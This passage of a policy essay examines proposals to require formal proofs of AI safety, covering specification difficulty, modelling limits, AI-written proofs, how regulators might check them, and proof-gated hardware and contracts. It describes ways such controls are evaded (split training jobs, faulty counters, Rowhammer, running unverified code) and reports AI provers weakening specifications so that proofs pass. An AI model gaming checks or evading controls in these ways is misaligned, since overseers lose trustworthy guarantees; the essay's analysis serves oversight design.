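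The repaired rule also applies to people the legislature probably didn't have in mind. A hospital that slightly adjusts a public model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would need a licence, however little computing it did. The drafter could exempt any job below 1% of T, but then a developer could train a model in hundreds of tiny exempt jobs. Rewording the rule can't solve the problems of the misreporting counter and the outside chip, which require tamper-resistant hardware and ways to find hidden chips.

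### Which rules can be specified today

A rule is generally easier to specify the less of the outside world it mentions. On that basis, some candidate rules rank as follows, from easiest to hardest:

| Rule | What the specification has to describe | What a valid proof could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | The program and the processor's instructions | Wrong answers; faulty hardware |
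| Access control | Valid credentials and what an attacker can send | A stolen password |
| Compute cap | Jobs, their histories and an honest counter | Copied models; other chips |
| Geofencing (a chip works only in a permitted area) | Where the chip physically is | Faked location signals |
| Screening DNA orders for harm | How a sequence affects living things | Biology that nobody understands yet |
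| "Cause no harm" | People, their interests, and what would otherwise have happened | Almost anything the drafters overlooked |

Even an easy rule such as access control has gaps, since a thief with the right password counts as a legitimate user. The order of the two middle rules is debatable. "The chip is inside this border" is a clearer statement than "these two jobs trained the same model", but a counter measures something inside the machine, while a chip's location usually has to be inferred from outside signals.

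DNA screening could rank several places higher in the table under a different rule. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Omohundro proposes that a biosafety board list the permitted sequences and that DNA synthesis machines make only those. Checking whether a sequence is on a list is about as simple as checking a password. The board would still have to do the hard biology, but the proof would not need to include it. Omohundro adds that the 2023 paper never proposed an automatic test of which sequences are safe. Readers understandably thought it did, because he and Tegmark wrote there that AI systems for biochemical design would not synthesise anything that wasn't "provably safe for humans". The list is more practical, but researchers would have to wait for the board before making anything new, and a customer might order several permitted pieces and join them together, much as a developer can split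 a training job.

A rule for a whole system is sometimes easier to write than rules for its parts. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a self-driving car. Nobody can write a formula for what counts as correctly recognising a pedestrian in a camera image, but engineers can specify what it means for the car to drive safely.

"Cause no harm" is at the bottom because "harm" is so hard to define. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests starting by giving each outcome a value between 0 and 1 and choosing a default value that represents what would be normal in the situation. An action then causes harm if it leads to an outcome below the default and some other action would have led to a better one. Suppose an AI adviser recommends surgery and the patient ends up at 0.6, when physiotherapy would have led to 0.8. The advice caused harm if the default is 0.7, but not if it is 0.5. So someone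 has to choose the values and the default before the definition can be applied, and those choices are what people would disagree about in the first place.

Drafters could replace harm with something easier to measure, but a capable AI might then satisfy the measure while defeating its purpose. For example, a system that must keep hospital admissions low could advise sick people to stay at home. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Specifications have to be more accurate for more capable systems.

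### The argument from Gödel's completeness theorem

Tegmark and Omohundro rely on a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel to argue that a safety property without a proof can be violated. This is their first step towards the claim in their subtitle that provably safe systems are "the only path to controllable AGI".

The completeness theorem applies to first-order logic, the standard logical language of mathematics. If a statement is true in every possible situation that fits a given list of axioms, whatever they are, then it can be proved from those axioms. So if a statement can't be proved from those axioms, it is false in some possible situation that fits them all.

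But that situation may not be the real one. Without the assumption that the counter never understates the work, for example, the original licence rule has no proof, and it does fail in a situation where the counter is faulty. Yet the counter in the actual data centre may work perfectly. A missing proof can mean that the system is unsafe, or only that the axioms omit the fact that makes it safe.

For a finite computer, complete axioms would close this gap. In principle, someone could list every state of the machine and what it does next on each input, so that only one machine would fit the axioms. Then, if there were no proof that the machine never enters a bad state, some sequence of inputs would lead it into one. Tegmark and Omohundro are right about this case, although one could show it without Gödel by checking every state. In practice, nobody could do that for an ordinary computer. Even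 one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, a number with 2,467 digits. A short proof can sometimes avoid the search, as the one about the array loop did.

The theorem applies to anything that fits the axioms, but a physical chip may not fit them. In an attack known as Rowhammer, a program reads one row of memory cells so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. If one axiom is that memory changes only when a program writes to it, that axiom is false for a chip vulnerable to Rowhammer, and an attacker can break a rule that has a valid proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* notes that attackers have hacked formally verified systems through the physical properties of their hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro's list of research challenges includes finding limits on the error of treating a physical device as a computation.

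In the comment on Ammann's reply, Omohundro makes a more modest claim that is easier to defend: a complex system without a proof is "very likely to be unsafe". This depends on how often complex systems have flaws and how hard attackers look for them, and the long history of security holes in ordinary software is decent evidence for it. The claim is a good reason to design important systems so that short proofs exist, but it does not show that proof is the only path to safety.

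### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) makes the most detailed case against these proposals. Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has the models or measurements to extend them to the physical events people fear most.

For example, before NASA landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to look for design errors in the lander's computer system. This did not guarantee that the landing would succeed, or even that the computer had no defective transistors. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

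Predicting effects on people is much harder. Dickson argues that the only precise way to tell whether a new virus is harmful would be to simulate the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes of a single, unusually simple cell's life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need accurate starting measurements. When scientists at Google mapped one cubic millimetre of a human brain, about a millionth of the whole, the data came to 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes). Dickson concludes that proofs will at best cover rough approximations of how AI systems behave in the world over short periods.

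Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is accurate whether the temperature turns out to be 20 or 45. This is called sound overapproximation, which means the model allows for everything that could happen and perhaps some things that couldn't. The counter in the licence example is a small case, because the proof holds even if the counter overstates the work.

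For viruses, Ammann suggests checking whether any protein the virus makes could help it enter a human cell, by comparing each one with every protein on the surface of human cells. If none could, the virus can't infect people. This is far less work than simulating a body, and it is cautious enough that it would also reject some useful gene therapies. But the check needs a complete list of those surface proteins and reliable predictions about every pair, and it would miss a virus that attacks crops. Ammann accepts that the full scheme is too hard for now. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds points out that biologists don't know what much of our RNA does, and calls proofs that DNA is safe "wildly past the state of the art".

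Another answer is a runtime monitor, which compares what happens with what the model predicted and switches to a more cautious backup if they differ. Hatfield-Dodds, in a comment on Ammann's reply, likes the idea but says it would be pointless if anyone believed they really had a guarantee. That seems too harsh, because the guarantee depends on the model, which the monitor tests. The more serious weakness is that a monitor helps only if the warning comes before the damage. It may suit a power station that slowly overheats, but not a laboratory that has already released a virus.

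Proponents also suggest approving a system for short periods only. In a design Ammann describes, an advanced AI controls a machine while a simple backup controller stands by. The verifier only has to show that over the next two steps or so, the backup could bring the machine back to safety. If it can't show this, the backup takes over. Errors in the model also have less room to add up over a few steps, as the figures of 99% and 37% illustrate. Somebody still has to prove that the backup can keep the machine safe from then on, but the backup is a much simpler controller than the AI. This approach works best where there is a safe state to return to. Short checks would miss harm that appears much later, such as advice that ruins someone's health after ten years.

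Proponents would start with narrow uses. Ammann considers the approach promising for electrical grids, supply chains and verified hardware, but unsuitable for chatbots because natural language is too open-ended. Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates discuss narrow, well-understood systems when arguing that the approach is feasible, but the dangers of advanced AI in general when arguing that it is important. This is a fair criticism of Tegmark and Omohundro, who hope for an AI that provably never lies, but it applies less to Ammann, who argues that many narrow guarantees would together provide broader protection, since securing power grids and water supplies would leave a hostile AI with fewer targets.

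Some of the disagreement is about what the proponents promise. Dickson reads them as promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replied, correctly, that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* asks for a measurable limit on the probability of failure, which need not be zero. But a nonzero limit helps less with the worst dangers. Dickson pointed out in the original article that even a 1% chance that a machine makes a dangerous pathogen is not much of a guarantee.

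Dickson's argument is stronger than the replies for the last two rules in the table, at least for now. The replies are convincing for rules where a cautious model can be simple and mistakes can be reversed. A first proof mandate should probably cover only rules of that kind, even though that would leave out some of the worst risks.

### Who would write the rules

Tegmark and Omohundro want humans to keep control of the specification, with AI helping to make sure it includes everything people want. A legislature would choose the acceptable risk, specialists such as a biosafety board would supply the facts, and engineers trained in logic would write the formulas. This work is slow and requires skill. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) describes the cost of writing specifications as the main limit on the use of formal verification, so people will be strongly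 tempted to let AI write them.

Using AI to translate a rule into a formal specification would be risky without careful review. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) reports that when an AI agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean, the software accepted 89.5% of the statements, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In another test, researchers gave an AI translator the deliberately false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The translator wrote that x was a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim had a valid proof. A licence rule with an impossible condition would likewise be easy to prove and would restrict nobody.

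AI can also get the description of the system wrong. When researchers asked Claude to describe how the program Etcd implements a method called Raft, it essentially reproduced the description in the original Raft paper. Claude's description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, say that an AI rewarded for finishing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it has to prove. That is a good reason not to let the party that supplies the proof also write the rule.

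People make such mistakes too. *DafnyCert* (2026) cites IronFleet, a verified system that runs across several computers, whose specification did not require it to carry out each request exactly once. The actual code did so, but code that made the same payment twice could also have passed verification.

*DafnyCert* calls a specification weak if two programs can satisfy it but give different outputs for the same input. This test is less useful for safety rules, which are weak on purpose, than for a sorting program, which should have only one right answer. A data centre obeys the licence rule whether it runs nothing or a thousand licensed jobs. Regulators could instead keep a collection of concrete cases with agreed answers and check every draft against it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests using AI to find cases where two drafts give different answers. The split training job is one such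 case, since the original licence rule allows it and the repaired rule doesn't.

If the specification is public, anyone can look for such cases. Outsiders can also challenge its assumptions, such as the assumption that the counter never understates the work. Ammann contrasts this with training an AI on a written list of principles, where people can read the principles but can't tell how they will affect the system's behaviour. Many systems can share one specification, so a mistake found once can be fixed for all of them.

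Few people can read formal logic, so the agreed cases should appear in ordinary language beside the formulas. Publication also helps attackers, who can search the text for gaps. For most rules, publishing is probably still worth it, because the public needs the text to find gaps that a determined attacker may find anyway. A list of dangerous DNA sequences is an exception, since it could tell an attacker what to make. A list of permitted sequences would be much safer to publish.

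## Producing and checking the proof

Once the specification is settled, somebody has to prove that the program meets it. Until recently, such proofs cost so much that few projects attempted them. AI has made proofs about ordinary software far cheaper, which weakens one of the oldest objections to mandating proofs. But nobody can yet prove that a large neural network is safe.

### From 20 person-years to a few weeks

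The seL4 kernel is the usual example of how much work such proofs used to take. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, reports that the kernel had 8,700 lines of C code in 2009 and that its proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle, a proof language. That is 23 lines of proof and half a working day for every line of code. At the same rate, a program of a million lines would need about 2,300 person-years.

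Maintaining a proof added to the work. Microsoft used an automatic solver called Z3 to catch thousands of defects, but Lean's developers recall that small edits to a program could break a proof about the whole program. A company that updates its software every week can't spend months repairing the proof each time.

Language models are unusually well suited to writing proofs. They sometimes make things up, but Kleppmann points out that this doesn't matter in a proof, because the checker rejects any invalid step and the model has to try again. A lawyer, by contrast, has to find the errors in an AI-written legal brief by reading it.

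*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives some idea of how much time AI could save by spring 2026. Its author used an AI model, Opus 4.6, to write a 7,800-line proof about a compiler in about 96 hours. A comparable proof had taken the author several months by hand. The article also mentions a Microsoft team that verified about 50 textbook algorithms and data structures within weeks, and a 39,000-line proof about the programming language Move that took less than a month. Experts in formal verification ran all these projects, so a company without such experts might save less time.

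AI has become good at finding mathematical proofs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote a complete Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days, mostly on its own. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is even longer, at 17.4 million lines, and passed six checkers. Proofs about software lack two advantages that these proofs had. Mathematicians had long agreed on what the two theorems state, and neither theorem depends on how a chip or an operating system behaves.

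### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, published the largest test so far of whether AI can prove properties of software already in use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that AI can now find and exploit bugs so easily that the usual defences are no longer enough.

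The researchers started from fuzz tests. In fuzzing, a computer feeds a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and watches for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this for many open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. Each test has an entry point, a small program that passes the input to one part of a library. The researchers turned these tests into proofs as follows:

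1. They compiled the entry point and its library into a single program for RISC-V, a type of processor.
2. They turned the test's expected outcome into a formal specification, which requires the program to exit normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. An assertion is a check that programmers write into the code, for example that a length is never negative.
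3. Claude wrote a proof in a language called Rocq.
4. Rocq's central checker compared the proof with the specification and accepted or rejected it.

A fuzz test may try billions of inputs, but the proof covers every possible input under 64 MB, and the number of those has more than 150 million digits. The method also saves much of the work of writing specifications, because the libraries' developers had already decided what their tests should check for.

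Claude completed proofs for 239 entry points in 123 libraries over a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs came to about 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 processor instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction.

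These numbers make the achievement look larger than it is. The people who verified seL4 wrote about 10,000 lines of proof per person-year, and at that rate 180 million lines would take 18,000 person-years. But human experts would have written much shorter proofs. The seL4 proof also establishes far more. It shows that the kernel does what its specification describes, while most of Claude's proofs show only that a program doesn't crash.

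The length of the proofs could also be a problem for a proof mandate. In the original form of proof-carrying code, every machine checks the proof before it runs the program. A small device may not have room for a proof of 600,000 lines. A regulator could check the proof once and sign the program, but then every device would have to trust the regulator's signature.

OpenNET reports that the work also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One, in the XML-reading library libexpat, was a buffer overflow, an error that lets a program write past the end of its assigned memory. Claude wrote fixes for the bugs. Where a library needed a fix, the proof applies only to the repaired version.

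In two further experiments, Claude proved that code matches a specification, not just that it doesn't crash. In one, it proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, follows the published standard. In the other, it wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that the interpreter matches a formal description of Python. The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and CPython, the standard one. The results agreed for 99.95% of the programs, and the roughly 850 differences were all due to known edge cases.

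Those test runs were necessary despite the proof. *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) explains that Python has no precise written definition, so in practice the language is whatever CPython does. A proof can show that the new interpreter matches the formal description, but the description itself has to be checked against CPython.

The no-crash proofs have other limits. Most personal computers and servers use x86 processors and most phones use ARM, so people mostly don't run the compiled programs that Claude verified. The proofs rely on a mathematical model of Linux and assume a fixed amount of memory. They cover only the code that the chosen entry points reach, and only programs that do one thing at a time, although many serious bugs appear when two parts of a program change the same data at once. Anthropic did publish the specifications for programs it couldn't verify, which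 helps outsiders judge how often the method fails.

Other groups soon reported proofs for more common processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof covering the behaviour of one complete Linux program on x86, including the standard C library inside it. In November, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) described how Google DeepMind's AI agents had proved security properties of the encrypted messaging service Signal in compiled ARM code.

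The Signal proof covers security properties as well as the absence of crashes. These include forward secrecy, which means that an attacker who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages, and post-compromise security, which means that a conversation becomes private again some time after a break-in. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean to prove these and related properties. The proof covers a small test program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole of Signal's library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

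These results suggest that developers could now comply with a rule that the software guarding an AI model's weights must never crash or leak a key on malicious input, at least for programs of modest size. A legislature might try a narrow mandate like this first.

### How often AI succeeds

The best evidence of how often AI fails, which published successes don't show, comes from a September 2025 benchmark. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models 12,504 formal specifications. For each one, the model had to write both a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. The team, which includes Tegmark, calls this vericoding, in contrast to "vibe coding", where a user describes a program in plain English and gets code without a proof that it is correct.

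| Language | Specifications | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% |
| Rust, with the Verus proof tool | 2,334 | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% |

Much of the gap probably comes from the tools, since Dafny passes most small steps to an automatic solver, while a Lean user has to spell out more of the argument. But the three sets of problems also differ in size, so the table isn't a clean comparison of the languages. Adding a plain-English description of the task made no significant difference, which suggests the models' difficulty wasn't in understanding the formulas.

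Proving an existing program correct is easier. The success rate on that task in Dafny rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. In a 2025 talk presenting the results, Tegmark said he expected all the scores to improve soon.

The 2025 scores are now out of date, and the closest newer result comes from a different task. In Theorem's *lf-lean*, AI models translated 1,276 statements in a textbook on software proofs from Rocq to Lean, and proved that each translation was faithful. The models completed 97% without help. People then solved six very hard statements in about two working days, and the models finished the rest. Theorem estimates that the whole job would otherwise have taken three person-months. The textbook is public and its exercises are meant for students, so the score probably overstates how well the models would do on a company's private code.

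A benchmark success rate also doesn't measure what share of companies could comply with a mandate. A developer needs only one valid proof and can make thousands of attempts. If they all fail, the developer can simplify the program to make the proof easier. But most benchmark problems are small and come with specifications already written.

### Why a large neural network is different

None of these results shows that a large neural network is safe. The program that runs such a network is fairly simple, consisting mostly of loops that multiply and add large tables of numbers. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* describes a start-up, SF-Tensor, that is already writing a formal description of the low-level language of Nvidia's chips to prove such programs correct.

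A proof of that kind would show that the chip does the arithmetic correctly. But the network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set by training, and the same verified program will run a harmless network or a dangerous one.

Researchers can prove some things about the weights too. Take a network with one input x, which lies between −1 and 1, two neurons, and an output y:

```
h1 = max(0, x)
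h2 = max(0, −x)
y  = h1 + h2
```

Suppose the rule is that y must never exceed 1. A quick method works out the range of each line in turn. It gives a range of 0 to 1 for both h1 and h2, and therefore 0 to 2 for y, which is too wide to confirm the rule. The rule is true because h1 and h2 can't both be positive, but the method doesn't account for this because it treats the two neurons separately.

The remedy is to split the problem into two cases. If x is at least 0, h2 is 0 and y is at most 1. If x is below 0, h1 is 0 and y is again at most 1. These cases cover every input, so the rule holds.

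But each neuron can double the number of cases. A network with 300 neurons of this type has up to 2^300 combinations, about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Good tools rule out most of these combinations in large groups, but no known method avoids this exponential growth in the worst case.

In 2017, a tool called Reluplex could prove properties of networks of about that size that were designed to advise drones on how to avoid collisions. It proved, for example, that most of these networks never return "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. This safety property is useful, and it is easy to state because each network has only five inputs, such as the other aircraft's distance and speed.

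Later tools can check much larger networks, but for weaker properties. The 2022 edition of an annual competition for these tools included an image classifier with about 138 million weights. Large language models can have more than a thousand times as many. The task was to prove that the classifier gives a particular picture the same label after tiny changes to its pixels, so the proof covers only pictures almost identical to the original.

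Faster tools wouldn't solve the problem alone, because someone has to write the property down. "The label doesn't change" can be written as a comparison of two outputs, without defining a cat. But "the model never helps anyone to make a weapon" needs a formula that picks out every answer that would help, among all possible texts, in any language or in code. As with the rule against causing harm, nobody knows how to write that formula. A proof mandate for whole models would therefore still amount to a ban, even though proofs have become much easier to find.

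### Deploying verified code instead of the network

Tegmark proposes having the most powerful networks discover new algorithms and write them out as verified code, then deploying only the code. If the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio worked out a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, Tegmark says, people would ask him for a program and verify it rather than put him at the controls.

The Python interpreter shows that AI can write a useful new program with a proof, but people already knew how interpreters work, and the language's rules were published. There is less evidence for the other half of the plan, getting a network to write down a skill that nobody has ever put into code. The example Tegmark gave in 2023 was a small network that had learned to add binary numbers.

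Nobody has measured how much capability this would lose. Tegmark conjectures that the loss will shrink as AI becomes more intelligent. He argues that cats can't code and people can write down a modest fraction of what they know, so a superintelligent AI might be able to write down most of what it knows. This is possible, but three cases are weak evidence for a trend, especially when nobody has observed the third. A more intelligent system may also acquire more skills that are hard to write down. Experienced radiologists can't turn everything they see in a scan into rules, and their expertise doesn't seem to make this easier.

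The loss would probably be small for tasks that already have a clear definition of success, such as compressing files, scheduling deliveries or encrypting messages, and verified code might even work better than a network for these. The loss would be large for recognising faces, translating novels or holding a conversation. Programmers tried for decades to write rules for such tasks, and neural networks replaced those rules because they worked much better. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) describes a similar divide within ordinary software. A database has a precise definition of correct behaviour, but no formula captures whether a user interface is right, because that depends on taste and on what users want.

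A mixed design could recover some of what is lost. For example, a network could forecast tomorrow's demand for electricity, and a verified program could decide how much power to send along each line. A bad forecast could waste money or even leave some homes without power, but it couldn't make the program overload a line if the program's description of the grid is accurate. This works when the dangerous part of a task is separate from the part that needs a network. It would help little with an AI adviser, because the dangerous part is the advice, which the network itself produces.

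### How a regulator should judge a submitted proof

Proofs that are easy to produce create a new problem for a regulator, who may receive thousands of them. Keles, who is optimistic about formal verification, argues in the November 2026 article that people now trust the phrase "formally verified" too readily. People still need to review the definitions, the model of the machine and the checker, though not the proof itself.

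In the past, the effort of verification offered some protection. Nobody was likely to spend 20 person-years on a trivial theorem, and experts read the result closely. Keles notes that the famous verified systems still had bugs. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, far beyond what those experts can read. A regulator would have to replace the experts' judgement with a standard procedure.

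The regulator should first check that the theorem is the one the law requires. Novaknown reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files (13%) that OpenAI released with its mathematics papers in October did not state the theorem that the paper claimed. This happened in a field where the correct statement is usually short.

A theorem can also be true and relevant but too weak. In spring 2026, AI agents wrote and verified lean-zip, a program for compressing files. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data under one gigabyte and then decompressing the result returns the original data. A compressor and decompressor that both left the data unchanged would satisfy this theorem without compressing anything. The theorem also doesn't cover files that the compressor didn't produce, such as damaged files or the malicious ones an attacker would send.

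Keles suggests naming the specific properties that have been verified instead of calling software "verified". A permit could, for example, read "exits normally on any input under 64 MB" instead of "verified safe".

A regulator can test the specification by altering the program to include a bug of the kind the law forbids. If a developer can still produce a valid proof for the altered program, the specification has a gap. A specification that passes several of these tests may still fail to rule out other bugs.

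Developers may also offer the results of a bug hunt in place of a proof. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had an AI model write a formal version of one of the company's programs, which led to 16 sets of fixes. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but point out that it doesn't prove the repaired code is correct.

A proof should come with a list of its assumptions, because some are easy to overlook. Andrews and Zhang had AI agents copy CPython's code into Lean, function by function, and prove theorems about the copies. One function counts the numbers in a range such as 0, 3, 6, 9. According to a comment beside the copy, every proof assumes that the step between the numbers isn't zero, because the real function would otherwise divide by zero. The proofs apply to the real function as long as every other part of Python that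 uses it rules out a step of zero first. A regulator would want to see where that happens.

The proofs also depend on the copies matching the original code. The agents tested each copy against the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, and a second agent reviewed it, but a copy could still differ from the original in some rare case. The project had covered 16% of CPython by November, so "613,318 lines of machine-checked Lean" would give a misleading picture of how much of Python is safe. The project was still worth doing because it led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

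Even a careful project can leave examiners a lot to read. The Signal proof depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor. That is far fewer than the 6.5 million lines of proof, but nearly ten times the amount of trusted software in Appel and colleagues' 2003 system. A regulator should require developers to mark these lines clearly and have its examiners spend most of their time on them.

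The regulator should check the proof on its own computers rather than accept the developer's report that it passed. It should use at least one checker that wasn't written by the developer of the proof language. Lean's developers say that disagreements between independent checkers expose bugs that neither would catch alone. The attack that Kumar demonstrated in 2026 shows that a clever author may fool two checkers with one proof, so a regulator might also keep one checker secret or choose among several at random.

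The regulator also has to make sure, for example through attestation, that the developer runs the program the proof is about. Otherwise a developer could prove that a harmless version is safe and run a different one.

**Testing the trusted base.** The compression program also shows why this step is necessary. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on lean-zip by a Claude agent. The author first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up early. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and tried more than 105 million inputs. They found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, whereas older programs of this type have had such errors for decades.

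But they did find one in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs to run. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes of memory. It calculated this sum with 64-bit numbers, which return to zero after 2^64 − 1. If a file's stated size was 2^64 − 1 bytes, the sum came out as 23. The runtime therefore reserved 23 bytes and then tried to read far more data into them. A file of only 156 bytes could trigger the error, which affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time. No theorem about lean-zip could have revealed it, because the proofs assumed that the runtime was correct.

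The fuzzers also crashed the part of lean-zip that reads a file's header. If the header gave the size of the file's contents as several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), the program tried to reserve that much memory. The agents that built lean-zip had never verified this part. Someone told only that the program was "verified" might not have thought to test that part.

One way to shrink the trusted base is to prove properties of the compiled program instead of its source code. Leip explains that the proof then doesn't depend on the compiler, and that one model of the processor works for programs in many languages. The compiled program includes its own runtime, so the proof would cover an error like the one in Lean. Keles agrees that this helps but considers the remaining base "still huge", because it includes descriptions of the processor and Linux.

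Those descriptions would be the same for thousands of submissions, so it would make sense for a public body to maintain one set, pay people to look for flaws in it, and require every developer to use it. Each regulator's examiners would then have much less to read. But a single error in the shared set could undermine every permit that relied on it. A regulator would need a record of those permits and a way to have the proofs redone quickly. If AI wrote the new proofs, this might now take weeks instead of decades.

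## Enforcing the requirement where software runs

A regulator that accepts proofs still needs a way to stop software that doesn't have one. Tegmark and Omohundro want the hardware to do this, so that breaking the rule is physically impossible and not just illegal. The hardware could check for a proof before a program starts or before each action it takes.

### Before a program starts, or before each action

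A computer can check a proof once, before a program starts, as with Necula and Lee's packet filters, and then run the program at full speed. But the proof must cover everything the program might do, and nobody can supply such a proof for a large language model.

A check before each action works even if a black box proposed the action, but it delays every action. A DNA synthesis machine can easily wait for a check because it may work on an order for hours, but a car that has to brake can't wait long.

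The two checks can work together. The program that guards the synthesis machine is small enough for its developer to prove correct before it starts. The program can then check every order from an AI that nobody understands.

### A provable contract, step by step

A provable contract, the gatekeeper between an AI and whatever it acts on, runs on secure hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro describe it as a generalisation of the smart contract, a program on a blockchain that carries out a transaction when certain conditions hold. Suppose a biosafety board has approved a list of a million DNA sequences, and a synthesis machine may make only those. An order would go as follows:

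1. An AI system proposes a sequence and attaches a proof that it is on the list.
2. The contract copies the order into protected memory and works out for itself what needs proof, namely that this sequence is on the current list.
3. A checker tests whether the attached proof establishes exactly that statement.
4. If it does, the machine makes the sequence from the protected copy. Otherwise it makes nothing.

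Without the protected copy, an attacker could submit a harmless order and swap it for a dangerous one after the check.

The machine can store one short fingerprint instead of the whole list. To produce it, the board computes a fingerprint of each sequence, combines the fingerprints in pairs to get a new fingerprint for each pair, and repeats this until only one is left. To prove that a sequence is on the list, the AI supplies the other fingerprints that the machine needs to compute the stored one from that sequence. A list of a million sequences requires about 20 of them, because 2^20 is about a million. Nobody knows a practical way to fake these fingerprints for a sequence that isn't on the list. Tegmark and Omohundro would let contracts check cryptographic evidence of this kind as well as formal proofs.

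Some rules also require the contract to keep records. If a laboratory may order only five grams of a substance a month, the contract has to track its earlier orders, and the laboratory could get around the limit by using two machines that don't share their records. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore propose networks of contracts, which could also help devices detect intruders.

They would use such networks to guard nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, because an AI might persuade, bribe or blackmail the few people in charge. But a contract that requires an authorisation code is only as secure as the code. They point out that the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000 for 15 years.

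### Changing the contract

Tegmark and Omohundro's meta-contracts, the formal rules about how other rules may change, need a procedure that a device can carry out. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes one. The device computes a fingerprint of the proposed update and checks each signature on it against a list of authorised signers. It counts each signer once and installs the update if at least k of the n signers have approved it. If k is 3 and n is 5, two signers cannot change the rules on their own. Small adjustments could require fewer signatures than a new set of rules would.

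An update can also change the list of signers, so three of the five could vote to remove the other two. A meta-contract could forbid this, but only if part of the device's software can never change. That part would have to recognise every update that breaks the restriction, however the update is written. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, consider such restrictions "most likely not feasible" on early versions of the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that a top-level meta-contract might even encode basic human values, which would be at least as hard to specify as "cause no harm".

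The owner of a device might also refuse to install a stricter rule. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne propose a licence that expires, perhaps after three months, and specifies the oldest version of the rules the device may use. A device without a current licence stops working. Operators could deliver licences by any route, including a one-way link, so a secure data centre wouldn't have to connect its chips to the internet.

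### Chips that run only proved code

Tegmark and Omohundro use the term "provably compliant hardware" for a device governed by a provable contract. Such an AI chip could run only code that has a valid proof of meeting the chip's specification. They compare this restriction to a law of physics, since a program could no more break it than a person could build a perpetual motion machine.

Such a chip needs secure storage for its keys and sensors that detect signs of tampering, such as unusual temperatures or electric fields. If the sensors detect an attack, the chip erases its keys. Without them, it can't sign statements about what it is running or decrypt models that developers have locked to it, so an attacker gains much less from opening it. A laboratory could similarly destroy dangerous biological material when someone breaks in.

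The "provably" in the name describes a goal that has not yet been met. Tegmark and Omohundro want a proof that the sensors detect every physically possible attack, but they list this as an unsolved problem. The chip's design would also need careful proof, because every chip built to a flawed design has the same flaw. Light Blue Touchpaper, a security research blog, describes a flaw in a processor's architecture as "quite likely impossible to fix or work around after deployment".

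Several of the parts already exist. Apple's products contain secure enclaves, separate areas of a chip that store keys and do cryptography. Many chips won't start up if the manufacturer hasn't signed their low-level software. Some AI chips support attestation, and the protection around it is being extended to larger groups of chips. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne noted that Nvidia's system for keeping data secret during a computation covered only one server. According to VentureBeat, the Vera Rubin system that Nvidia announced in January 2026 encrypts every connection among 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors.

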